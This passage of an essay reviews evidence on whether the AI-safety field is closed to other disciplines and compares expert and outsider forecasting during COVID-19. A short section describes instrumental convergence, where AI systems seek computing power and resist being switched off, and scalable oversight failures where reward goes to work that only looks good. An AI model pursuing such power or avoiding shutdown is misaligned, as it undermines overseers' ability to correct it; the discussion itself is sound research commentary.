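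A better test would focus on the premises where historians and politicians should have an advantage. Organisers could ask them, AI researchers and superforecasters whether a particular legislature will pass binding rules within a year of a serious AI accident, whether a government will enforce a rule against its largest AI company, or whether two rival states will let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Such questions resolve within a few years, and organisers could use a simple rule like "no new law" as a baseline. If the historians and politicians clearly beat that baseline and the other groups did not, AI-safety researchers would have a strong reason to give more weight to their views on the serious-failure premise.

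## Surveys, interviews and citation studies of how closed the field is

Historians and political scientists can correct the AI-risk argument only if they and AI-safety researchers read one another's work. Critics have said for years that this rarely happens because the AI-safety community is closed to outsiders. Researchers have since tried to measure how closed it is by counting joint papers, reviewing the literature, and asking people what they know and whom they work with. They found that the community is separated from other fields, but their best-known figure probably exaggerates the separation, and some of the barriers are in the other fields.

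### The charge of a closed community

Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp both worked in existential risk research, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that one outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach, has dominated the field since its founding. It combines transhumanism, which sees value in people becoming more than human, with total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible total of well-being, partly by bringing more happy people into existence. It also includes strong longtermism, the view that an action's effects on the far future can matter more than its effects on people alive now.

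These ideas influence what the field counts as a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk is the most widely used, counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major new technology would then be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They think many people would find this hard to accept.

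They also give evidence that the outlook is unusual. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. Bostrom's two best-known papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations by May 2021, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24. The comparison is a little unfair because the second paper was only three years old. Much of the field's money came from a few technology billionaires. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI.

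Most of this evidence is about values rather than knowledge. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative moral view may still be correct, and philosophers don't agree on an alternative. The values matter mainly for the last of Carlsmith's premises, that losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who rejects all three parts of the techno-utopian approach can still think AI is likely to take power from nearly everyone, and object to that. The critique is stronger when applied to proposed remedies, because if the future could contain a vast number of happy people, a tiny reduction in existential risk can seem to justify almost any sacrifice today, and even dangerous emergency measures.

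The paper's reception is evidence about how the community treats critics. According to Cremer's post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, the published version was the 28th, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. She wrote that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and that some people tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Senior scholars warned privately that people who criticised central figures in effective altruism could lose their funding, though Cremer said she didn't know whether the warnings were justified.

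Several funders answered in the comments. One said the paper wouldn't count against its authors in any funding decision he made. Another wrote that whoever had predicted retaliation didn't speak for Open Philanthropy. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to help fund in-depth criticism of the movement. Other readers thought the paper was badly argued. One complained that it covered too much and often made claims without arguing for them. For example, it questioned speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones without presenting the best arguments for doing so. The same reader thought funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong and harmful arguments, but several others strongly disagreed.

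The funders' promises are reassuring but easy to make, and a better test would be whether the funders later gave grants to people who had criticised the field. Fear of losing funding can also keep people quiet even if no funder would punish them. Still, the critique wasn't suppressed. Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished it as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton, who studied AI safety from outside the field, began tracing its money and institutions in spring 2022. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, describes a tightly connected network with its own online forums, career advisers, forecasters, research agenda and competitions offering up to $1 million in prizes. A growing number of newcomers had no ties to effective altruism, but they still had to pass through institutions shaped by its ideas. In an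 algorithmic monoculture, many businesses depend on the same few AI models. Ahmed asks whether AI safety could become an epistemic monoculture, in which one set of ideas crowds out the others. If so, its members' errors would be highly correlated.

Ahmed posed this as a question, and her evidence doesn't answer it. She traced funding, which shows who paid for what but not how much the recipients agree. She also wrote that the idea of safety behind the British government's 2023 AI summit concerned a future hundreds of years away. That describes the worry poorly, since Carlsmith's estimate runs only to 2070. A reader replied that the community would soon change, because computer-security specialists and other newcomers would outnumber its longtime members. If the newcomers also brought new collaborators, that should be visible in joint papers.

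### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI-safety researchers write papers with AI-ethics researchers. AI ethics studies harms such as biased hiring software and intrusive surveillance. Because it draws on law, critical theory and social studies of technology, it is one of the easiest fields in which AI-safety researchers can meet people trained in those subjects.

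Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published at 12 computer-science venues from 2020 to 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They labelled each author by the keywords in all their papers, then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set.

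Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same field. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about half. They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but this can't be quite right. By their definition, someone with only safety papers could never have written with someone with only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be both. Since some links cross fields, they must have used looser labels, perhaps the field each author published in more.

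Their other results fit that explanation. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within the field. If every author belongs to one side or the other, those figures imply that 83.1% of all links stay within a field. But 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields. Many of the people whom the headline figure seems to separate may therefore have done some work in both.

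The method also makes some of the separation automatic, because the same papers determine both authors' labels and their links. Two people who wrote all their papers together will have the same label, whatever their wider interests. Roytburg and Miller checked their results by shuffling labels randomly among authors, but this doesn't solve the problem, because shuffling also breaks the connection between people's papers and their labels.

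They also argue that contact between the fields depends on a small number of people. To test this, they looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The shuffled labels are a useful comparison here:

| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
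| Safety–ethics pairs with a chain of five steps or fewer | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows are weak evidence of a special problem between safety and ethics, because a few prolific people connect most of the network even when the labels are random. The last row is better evidence of separation, because fewer pairs have a short chain than chance would predict. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers have a chain that short. By this measure, an ethics researcher is slightly closer to the average safety researcher than to the average ethics researcher.

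So the two fields are somewhat separate, but it is hard to say by how much. An AI-safety researcher might read sociologists for years and cite them often without this showing up in a network of co-authors. The study also covers only computer science venues, so it provides almost no evidence about contact with historians or political scientists, who mostly publish elsewhere.

Both fields have reasons to keep their distance. In Roytburg and Miller's account, people in AI ethics complain that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now, while engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system. More joint conferences might help with the second complaint, because the two groups could work out what a fair system would have to do. The first complaint is partly a disagreement about how likely extinction is, which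 more meetings won't necessarily resolve.

### How much counts as AI safety

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, dispute the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. On 1 November 2023, they searched two large databases of academic papers. They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. They screened 2,666 papers from the databases and 117 from the citations, and kept 383.

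Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or blurry images that cause a program to misclassify its input. Others covered deliberate attacks on AI systems, poor monitoring, and robots or software agents that take dangerous actions while learning by trial and error. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks. They worry that presenting it as a project to prevent extinction will drive away people who could contribute.

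Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search was bound to find a broad field, because it covered any paper on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Engineers use "robust" for almost any method that tolerates bad data, and someone who makes a program better at recognising blurry photographs may have no opinion about losing control of AI. The review also leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work, although much of the existential-risk argument developed there. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this and call for a study that includes both sites.

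Their findings don't contradict Ahmed's description, because a small, closely connected community can exist within a much larger group of engineers who use the same name for different work. Most of the breadth is also technical. A literature can cover noisy data, hostile attacks and unsafe robots without including anyone who knows how governments respond to accidents. But the review identifies people who could help with some steps of the AI-risk argument. Aviation-safety engineers, for example, know a lot about how organisations handle near misses, which is relevant to Carlsmith's question of whether warning shots will lead to action.

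### What AI researchers say about working with other fields

Surveys and interviews can help explain why researchers stay within their own field, which counting papers can't do. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., August 2026) reports a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17. Both asked about collecting data directly from people through experiments, surveys, interviews or fieldwork, which is one kind of work that crosses disciplines. Such research could show, for instance, whether people can tell when a chatbot is manipulating them.

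Researchers in technical, governance and sociotechnical work all said they would like to work across disciplines more than they do. (Sociotechnical researchers study AI systems together with the people and institutions around them.) Technical researchers did so less often than the others. They also had a weaker preference for studying people over methods such as automated tests. When the problem was serious and already happening, sociotechnical researchers rated human studies 0.74 points higher than the alternatives, compared with about 0.42 points for technical researchers. Both groups' preference was about 0.33 points weaker for future problems. The estimates therefore imply that technical researchers had almost no preference between the methods in the survey's human extinction scenario.

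That may be reasonable, since nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, though researchers can study how today's operators respond when an AI system gives them misleading information. Practical obstacles also seemed to matter more than hostility. When participants rated barriers from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, compared with 1.2 for doubts about whether human studies are useful or robust and 0.93 for worries about their careers. One interviewee said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had abandoned a study of people using AI that would have cost about $300,000.

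The interviews show that culture still matters for some people. A doctoral student described disguising an interest in social questions as ordinary AI research because their adviser cared only about benchmarks and reaching AGI. A woman in theoretical research avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as women's work. Another participant suspected AI-safety researchers of being prejudiced against traditional academia and of believing that much of the good research had come from elsewhere. These are individual accounts, so they can't show how common such attitudes are.

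The sample probably makes the field look more open than it is. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the different disciplines together, which a researcher with no interest in other fields would be less likely to attend. Everyone on the team had done research with people, so they were also studying the acceptance of their own kind of work. Their definition excludes most history, because a historian who spends years in the archives of a nuclear regulator isn't collecting new data from people. An AI-safety researcher could therefore embrace everything Bo and colleagues recommend and never consult a historian.

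### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

AI-safety researchers similarly complain that many experts dismiss the risk without knowing the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

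Severin Field asked experts how well they knew several concepts, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. For example, a system built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes would both benefit from more computing power, and neither could do its job if someone switched it off. This idea is one of the main reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power that nobody meant them to have.

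The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. If an AI writes a million lines of code, for example, a person can't check every line, but might use other AI systems to look for faults and explain them. Without such a method, developers could reward a system for work that looks good but isn't. Carlsmith argues that this is part of what makes alignment difficult.

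Field found that people who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. He infers that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The link was weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). At least some experts must also have accepted much of the idea without knowing its name, because about 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, while only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence.

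Gaps in vocabulary are common within machine learning too. In the same survey, 43% of respondents were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, the standard idea of training a system to minimise errors on its data. AI-safety researchers also knew slightly less than other respondents about the machine-learning concepts surveyed. A critic could use Field's reasoning to argue that AI-safety researchers worry because they know too little about machine learning, and the correlations alone would not refute this.

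Selection is another possible explanation. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it and perhaps to take a job in AI safety, where they learn the vocabulary. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample could account for much of the correlation on their own. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57, while the academics' was 3.27. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety researchers also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, and that individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. This would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2 even if knowing the concept made no difference to anyone else's views.

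Field also ran an experiment that could help separate the two explanations. He randomly assigned each participant a short passage to read and asked about their beliefs before and after. Three passages warned about advanced AI or other dangerous technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about preventing misuse of AI. If unfamiliarity caused the scepticism, reading the arguments should have reduced it. Participants' views moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

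This result is weak evidence against a simple version of the unfamiliarity explanation. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also very different from learning a field. The sceptics in the 2022 forecasting tournament hardly changed their views after months of argument either, but machine-learning researchers might respond differently to technical evidence than generalist forecasters do. A better study would randomly offer some researchers a serious course on AI safety and others a course on something else, then compare their views a year later.

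Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten responded. Those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded his survey. Even so, the answers don't suggest that mainstream AI researchers reject the subject outright. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

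Larger surveys also find worry outside the AI-safety community. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, surveyed thousands of researchers who had published machine-learning papers. According to Field, roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI progress above 10%. This makes it hard to dismiss the concern as the belief of one internet forum. But it doesn't show that the concern is well-founded, because these researchers know no more than other computer scientists about how governments and companies respond to danger.

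### When journals turn the subject away

AI-safety researchers could be open to other fields and still be isolated if those fields refused to consider their work. The economist Jakub Growiec, who had spent his career on the theory of economic growth, says this happened when he and Klaus Prettner wrote a paper on the economics of existential risk from AI. The paper concludes that in most circumstances even a very small probability of extinction justifies spending more to reduce it. According to Growiec, conference audiences received the paper well, but journals rejected it seven times without sending it to reviewers. One rejection came from *Futures*, an interdisciplinary journal about the study of the future, whose editors said the topic was outside its scope.

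Another journal did send it out for review, then rejected it. The reviewers complained that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. Growiec answered that they had to be subjective, since nobody can collect data on past human extinctions, and that the main conclusion didn't depend on any particular figure. He thinks that economics journals prefer studies based on data, and that such studies of AI describe systems that are already out of date. He also suspects editors find the subject of extinction frightening.

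Seven rejections are weaker evidence of prejudice than they sound, because journals reject many papers without review. If each journal rejected 80% of its submissions this way, an ordinary paper would have about a 21% chance of seven such rejections in a row (0.8⁷). At 50%, the chance would be under 1%. These rates are illustrative, and the paper may have had faults that its author doesn't mention. Another researcher replied to Growiec that he had published about ten papers on transformative AI in peer-reviewed journals, after many rejections. Growiec himself mentions a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research and an article in a leading journal by the Stanford economist Chad Jones. Economists can therefore publish on the subject, though with difficulty.

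Growiec should also have given a better answer to the reviewer who thought it too absolute to assume that people could never reverse an AI takeover. He joked that he must have missed the fact that film heroes might really win, but whether people could regain control is an important part of the disempowerment premise. AI-safety researchers who want outsiders to examine their arguments should expect some of the criticism to concern assumptions that everyone in their own circle accepts.

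The dispute over AI 2027 raised the same issue, but this time the critics wanted journals involved. The scenario appeared online in 2025, with long supplements explaining its forecasts. The blogger titotal then published a detailed critique of the model behind the predicted dates. Cowen called the critique excellent and took it as a sign that the work should have been submitted to a journal.

One problem was how quickly the model assumed AI would learn to do longer tasks. In some runs, each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, ten doublings take about 33 months, twenty take about 44, and task length becomes infinite after 50. So if the goal is ten doublings away, an AI that starts a thousand times further back, or about ten more doublings, would reach it only 11 months later. With a constant doubling time of five months, the delay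 would be 50 months. Accelerating growth isn't absurd, since an AI that could complete any task would have no maximum task length. But if the shape of the curve largely determines the date, the forecast needs strong evidence for that shape, and measurements of current AI systems matter much less than readers might think.

Mowshowitz objected to Cowen's heading about modelling errors in "AI doom circles", and did not think a good public critique proved that the work belonged in a journal. AI research moves fast, and people in the field often share results without waiting for peer review. In this case people found the errors anyway, and anyone could read both the model and the critique.

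One of Mowshowitz's readers defended peer review, in which an independent editor chooses reviewers to examine the work before the public sees it, and the authors must respond well enough to satisfy the editor. The reader argued that a critique after publication depends on someone volunteering a lot of time, and usually reaches fewer people than the original. Many people will see pages of technical supplements and assume that the forecast is sound. The reader also thought that AI 2027 had accepted only some of titotal's points and hadn't clearly explained why it ignored others.

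This is a good argument for independent review before publication, but a weaker one for relying on journals. If Growiec's experience is typical, an editor might have rejected AI 2027 as too speculative, and then no reviewer would have checked the growth curve. Funders could instead pay outside specialists to review influential forecasts, and publish the reviews and the authors' replies alongside the forecasts. Someone independent would need to choose the reviewers, to limit correlated errors. For AI 2027, a statistician could have tested how much the dates depended on the growth curve, and a political scientist could have examined how governments behave in the scenario.

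## How accurate experts and outsiders were in the pandemic

When Cowen compared AI experts with American public-health experts, he assumed that the public-health experts had been overconfident during the pandemic. Enough specialists wrote down forecasts in 2020 for researchers to check that assumption. The comparison also suggests that people would have done better to listen to someone else, but that claim needs separate evidence.

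Complaints about pandemic experts often mix up several kinds of mistake. An expert who predicts 30,000 deaths when 75,000 people go on to die has made a bad forecast. One who claims certainty when the evidence is thin has communicated badly, even if the claim turns out to be true. A decision to close schools depends partly on a value judgement about how much lost education is acceptable in order to prevent deaths. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about that, so a forecasting record can't settle it.

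### British experts and the public

In April 2020, a few weeks into the UK's first lockdown, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. Everyone made four predictions about the end of 2020 and, for each, gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. For the main comparison, Recchia and colleagues used only the quarter of the public respondents who did best on a numeracy test.

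| Prediction for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Numerate laypeople's median | Experts' ranges that held the outcome | Numerate laypeople's ranges that held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 36% | 16% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 40% | 12% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 57% | 27% |

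At 75% confidence, well-calibrated ranges would have held about three of the four outcomes. The experts' ranges held 1.8 on average (45%), compared with 0.7 (17%) for numerate laypeople and 0.5 for the public as a whole. The experts were therefore overconfident by 30 percentage points, but the numerate laypeople were overconfident by 58. Someone who stops trusting experts and asks a layperson instead will be worse informed. It would be more sensible to keep the experts' estimate and allow for a much wider range around it.

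The numerate laypeople seem to have lacked an accurate fatality rate rather than skill at arithmetic. Their median estimates of 25,000 deaths and 800,000 infections imply about 31 deaths per 1,000 infections, almost exactly the rate they gave when asked directly. That rate was far too high, perhaps because they were thinking of deaths among confirmed cases, which exclude the many untested infections. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have known the early published estimates of the fatality rate. If so, laypeople could have closed part of the gap by looking up those estimates, provided they knew to look for them.

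The experts' lead was smallest on deaths, the question that mattered most to the public. Their median forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5 and the numerate laypeople's by a factor of 3, and the difference in proportional error was not statistically significant. The other three outcomes all depend on fatality rates that Imperial College London estimated later that year, so the forecasts were judged partly against experts' calculations. The experts were volunteers from social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists. Everyone gave a best guess before a range, which tends to make people's ranges too narrow.

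*Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a similar result from another British survey, from March 2020. Health workers predicted the pandemic's course better than other people did, but still inaccurately.

Specialists can also overestimate epidemics. Recchia and colleagues cite research that found forecasters predicted too many deaths in the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Four of seven best-case predictions exceeded the final toll. They also cite an analysis of 27 studies in which professionals gave 90% ranges for questions in their own fields. In every study, the ranges contained the true answer less than 90% of the time on average. Overconfidence is therefore normal among experts. Tetlock and his colleagues found that it tended to be greater among those who often advised policymakers or got interview requests from journalists.

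### What American modellers expected

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes thirteen surveys of American infectious-disease modellers between February and May 2020. Forty-one modellers took part, about 19 in a typical week. McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probabilities into one forecast, weighting each expert equally.

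In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the combined forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The year-end count was about 337,000. A model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. As a group, the specialists were worried well before the official numbers justified it, and their main error was underestimating how bad the outbreak would be.

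The experts were less accurate at predicting the number of confirmed cases by the end of the week. In the first four surveys, the median of their combined forecast was on average 51% too low. The forecasts improved after McAndrew and Reich began sending the experts weekly feedback in March. In the last nine surveys, the average error was only 2.5%, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel in that average. Each of the thirteen combined 90% ranges contained the true number. That is slightly better than expected, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would achieve it about a quarter of the time (0.9^13 ≈ 0.25), and McAndrew and Reich think the ranges were perhaps too broad.

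Narrower ranges from the same project look much worse. According to Recchia and colleagues, the experts' combined 80% range for cases on 22 March was about 7,000 to 24,000, but the true number was about 33,000. For 29 March the top of the range was 81,500, but the country had 139,000 cases, more than the highest number that 15 of the 18 modellers had given as possible. So when cases were growing fastest, most of the individual experts were overconfident about events less than two weeks away.

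McAndrew and Reich also compared each expert with an artificial "unskilled" forecaster, which spreads probability evenly between the lowest and highest values that any expert proposed. In the first five surveys, the median expert predicted weekly cases less accurately than this forecaster. A typical expert would therefore have scored better by treating every value in that range as equally likely, although the range itself drew on the whole group's knowledge. Giving more weight to experts with better records did not improve the combined forecast much, because no expert was consistently more accurate than the rest.

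The experts were furthest off about the total number of infections, which they could not observe directly. They thought tests had confirmed between 6% and 16% of infections. Most later studies put the number of infections in early March a hundred to a thousand times higher than the experts and models of the time did.

Trained generalists did about as well as experts on the one question that allows a direct comparison. In early May 2020, the experts' median forecast for American COVID-19 deaths that year was 256,000, and the median on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and score forecasts, was 197,000. The experts' median was closer to the final count, which fell within both groups' 80% ranges.

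### Physicists and programmers among the forecasters

From April 2020, American researchers collected weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from any team that wanted to submit them. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 of these models over 79 weeks on forecasts one to four weeks ahead. The score penalises forecasts for wide ranges and for outcomes outside those ranges. It is relative to a baseline that predicts the same number of deaths as last week, so a score of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline. An ensemble forecast combined all the eligible models.

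| Forecast | Error relative to baseline | 95% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| University of Massachusetts, the best single model | 0.63 | 93% |
| Dean Karlen, a physicist | 0.64 | 86% |
| Steve McConnell, a software engineer | 0.74 | 80% |
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation | 0.79 | 59% |
| Johns Hopkins infectious-disease group | 0.99 | 82% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |

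The ensemble was more accurate overall than any individual model, though the best one came very close. The ensemble ranked first less often than any of them, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Some individual models gave ranges that were far too narrow, including three whose 95% ranges contained the outcome only about a third of the time.

The results for outsiders are more surprising. Karlen's model was the second-best single model, and McConnell's beat those of several well-known public-health groups. Other outsiders and several academic teams did worse than the baseline. Karlen and McConnell were trespassing in that they had no training in epidemiology, but they made numerical forecasts and found out each week how wrong they had been. An outsider who publishes one essay about how a pandemic will end doesn't get that regular feedback.

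Even the ensemble was poor at turning points. Most models predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. During some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained less than 80% of the outcomes. Although new data arrived every day, error grew with distance. Compared with forecasts one week ahead, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error, and those from the two teams that looked 20 weeks ahead had roughly three to four times as much.

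*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) summarises studies from Germany, Poland and Britain in which human forecasters beat the models chosen for comparison at predicting COVID-19 cases but did worse than the combined models at predicting deaths. Self-described experts showed the same pattern. A plausible reason is that deaths follow cases by several weeks, so a model can largely calculate them from earlier cases, while cases depend more on how people will behave next.

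### Masks and airborne spread

The public remembers official statements better than forecast ranges. On 29 February 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public, but that health workers needed them to care for the sick.

Scientists knew less than Adams implied. Few good trials had tested masks on the general public, and specialists were still arguing about whether people without symptoms could spread the virus. Hospitals really were short of masks. But Adams presented an uncertain factual claim and a value judgement about who should get scarce masks as if both were fact. He could have said that masks might help, that nobody knew how much, and that nurses needed them more, and many people would have accepted both the claim and the judgement.

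The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public-health agency, changed its advice on 3 April to recommend cloth face coverings, citing new evidence that people without symptoms could infect others. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended fabric masks in some public settings on 5 June. That month Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease specialist, said that concern about the shortage had influenced the early advice.

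New evidence explains part of the change in mask advice, so a lack of candour doesn't fully explain the original advice. But the idea that a disease could spread without obvious illness predated the pandemic. Windows on Theory's *experts shmexperts* (2020) quotes Fauci saying in 2019 that his greatest worry was a respiratory illness that could spread before people were sick enough to stay in bed. Officials who took that possibility seriously had reason to hedge their advice about masks in February 2020.

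The WHO made a similar mistake on 28 March 2020, when it posted on social media, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly through droplets people produce when they cough, sneeze or speak, and that these soon fall to the ground. Airborne particles are smaller, stay in the air longer and can build up in a closed room.

The WHO had some evidence for its view, since infected people mostly infected those close to them. But people standing close together also inhale more of the fine particles in each other's breath, so this pattern fitted both explanations. News soon spread of a choir in Washington state that had rehearsed for two and a half hours on 10 March with one infected singer. Investigators later found that 52 of the other 60 people present had caught or probably caught the disease. It is hard to explain so many infections by droplets that fall to the floor within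 a metre or two.

In July 2020, 239 scientists publicly urged health authorities to recognise airborne spread. Within days, the WHO accepted that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It described the risk of inhaling the virus more clearly in spring 2021, and by December 2021 its public pages used the word "airborne".

In March 2020, the WHO treated airborne spread as disproved when it was only unproven. The error was serious because opening windows and meeting outdoors were easy precautions, so even a moderate chance of airborne spread would have justified recommending them. Specialists admitted a lot of uncertainty when asked. That month, one of McAndrew and Reich's ranges for American deaths began at 6,000, and another, two weeks later, ended at 1.7 million. The official statements conveyed almost none of this uncertainty.

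### Outsiders who expected few deaths

Richard Epstein, a law professor at New York University, published an article on 16 March 2020 that predicted about 500 American deaths and fewer than 50,000 worldwide, according to a Reason report quoted in Econlib's *the world is what it is*. He soon raised the American figure to 5,000 and called the original number a mistake. In an addendum of 24 March, which the Hoover Institution (2020) published with the article, he noted that 592 Americans had already died. He still thought his revised estimate would be far more accurate than the common claim that a million might die. Hoover later amended the correction because it had misstated which number was wrong.

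The toll passed 5,000 within about ten days and reached 50,000 in late April. By the end of the year it was nearly seventy times Epstein's revised estimate. He compared himself favourably with forecasts in the millions, but Legal Planet's *Richard Epstein Strikes Again* (2020) points out that Imperial College's widely reported estimate of two million American deaths assumed no government intervention. Lockdowns meant that this condition never held. Critics who list the estimate among the experts' failures make the same mistake as Epstein by treating it as an unconditional forecast.

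ABA Journal's *Law prof suggests COVID-19 will gradually weaken* describes Epstein's theory that milder strains would take over because deadly ones would kill their hosts before they could spread. This can happen with a disease that kills quickly. But people with COVID-19 usually passed it on within days of catching it, while those who died mostly did so weeks later, so killing the host did little to limit a deadlier strain's spread. A virologist could have explained this in a few minutes. Epstein's article nevertheless circulated among conservatives close to President Trump and several officials in his administration.

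John Ioannidis is a Stanford professor of medicine and epidemiology, though he too appears on lists of outsiders who got the pandemic wrong. He disagreed with most of his colleagues about how to respond. In a March 2020 essay for the health-news site STAT, quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *This would translate to about 10,000 deaths*, he supposed that 1% of Americans would catch the virus and 0.3% of those infected would die, which gives about 10,000 deaths in a population of 330 million.

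Ioannidis based the 0.3% fatality rate on the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship where seven of about 700 infected people had died. He adjusted for the passengers' age and gave a wide range, from 0.05% to 1%, in a passage that Rad Geek People's Daily reproduces. This was reasonable given so little data. His weak assumption was that only 1% of the population would be infected. For 337,000 people to die at a fatality rate of 0.3%, about a third of the population would have to catch the virus. Even at a fatality rate of 1%, the top of his range, about a tenth would have to catch it. Nobody had immunity to the new virus, and he gave no reason in that passage to think infections would stay at 1%.

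Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair* defends Ioannidis by arguing that 10,000 deaths was the low end of what he thought possible, and that he also mentioned a toll close to that of the 1918 flu. The magazine later listed several errors and omissions in the article. The defence is partly right, because Ioannidis was asking for better data and did not claim to know the answer. But he called the 0.3% fatality rate a "mid-range guess" and said that 10,000 deaths would be lost in the usual uncertainty about deaths from flu-like illness, so many readers understandably took the 10,000 as a forecast. His mistake was therefore largely one of communication, while Epstein made a bad forecast from a bad theory.

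### Did the rationalists see it coming?

Rationalists often cite their early warnings about COVID-19 as evidence of good judgement, and sometimes as a reason to take their worries about AI seriously. The best-known warning is *Seeing the Smoke*, which Jacob Falkovich published on his blog on 27 February (Putanumonit, 2020) and LessWrong republished the next day (Falkovich, 2020). It describes a 1960s experiment in which researchers let smoke into a room. People who were alone quickly left, but most stayed if two others seemed unconcerned. Falkovich thought the public was ignoring the virus for the same reason.

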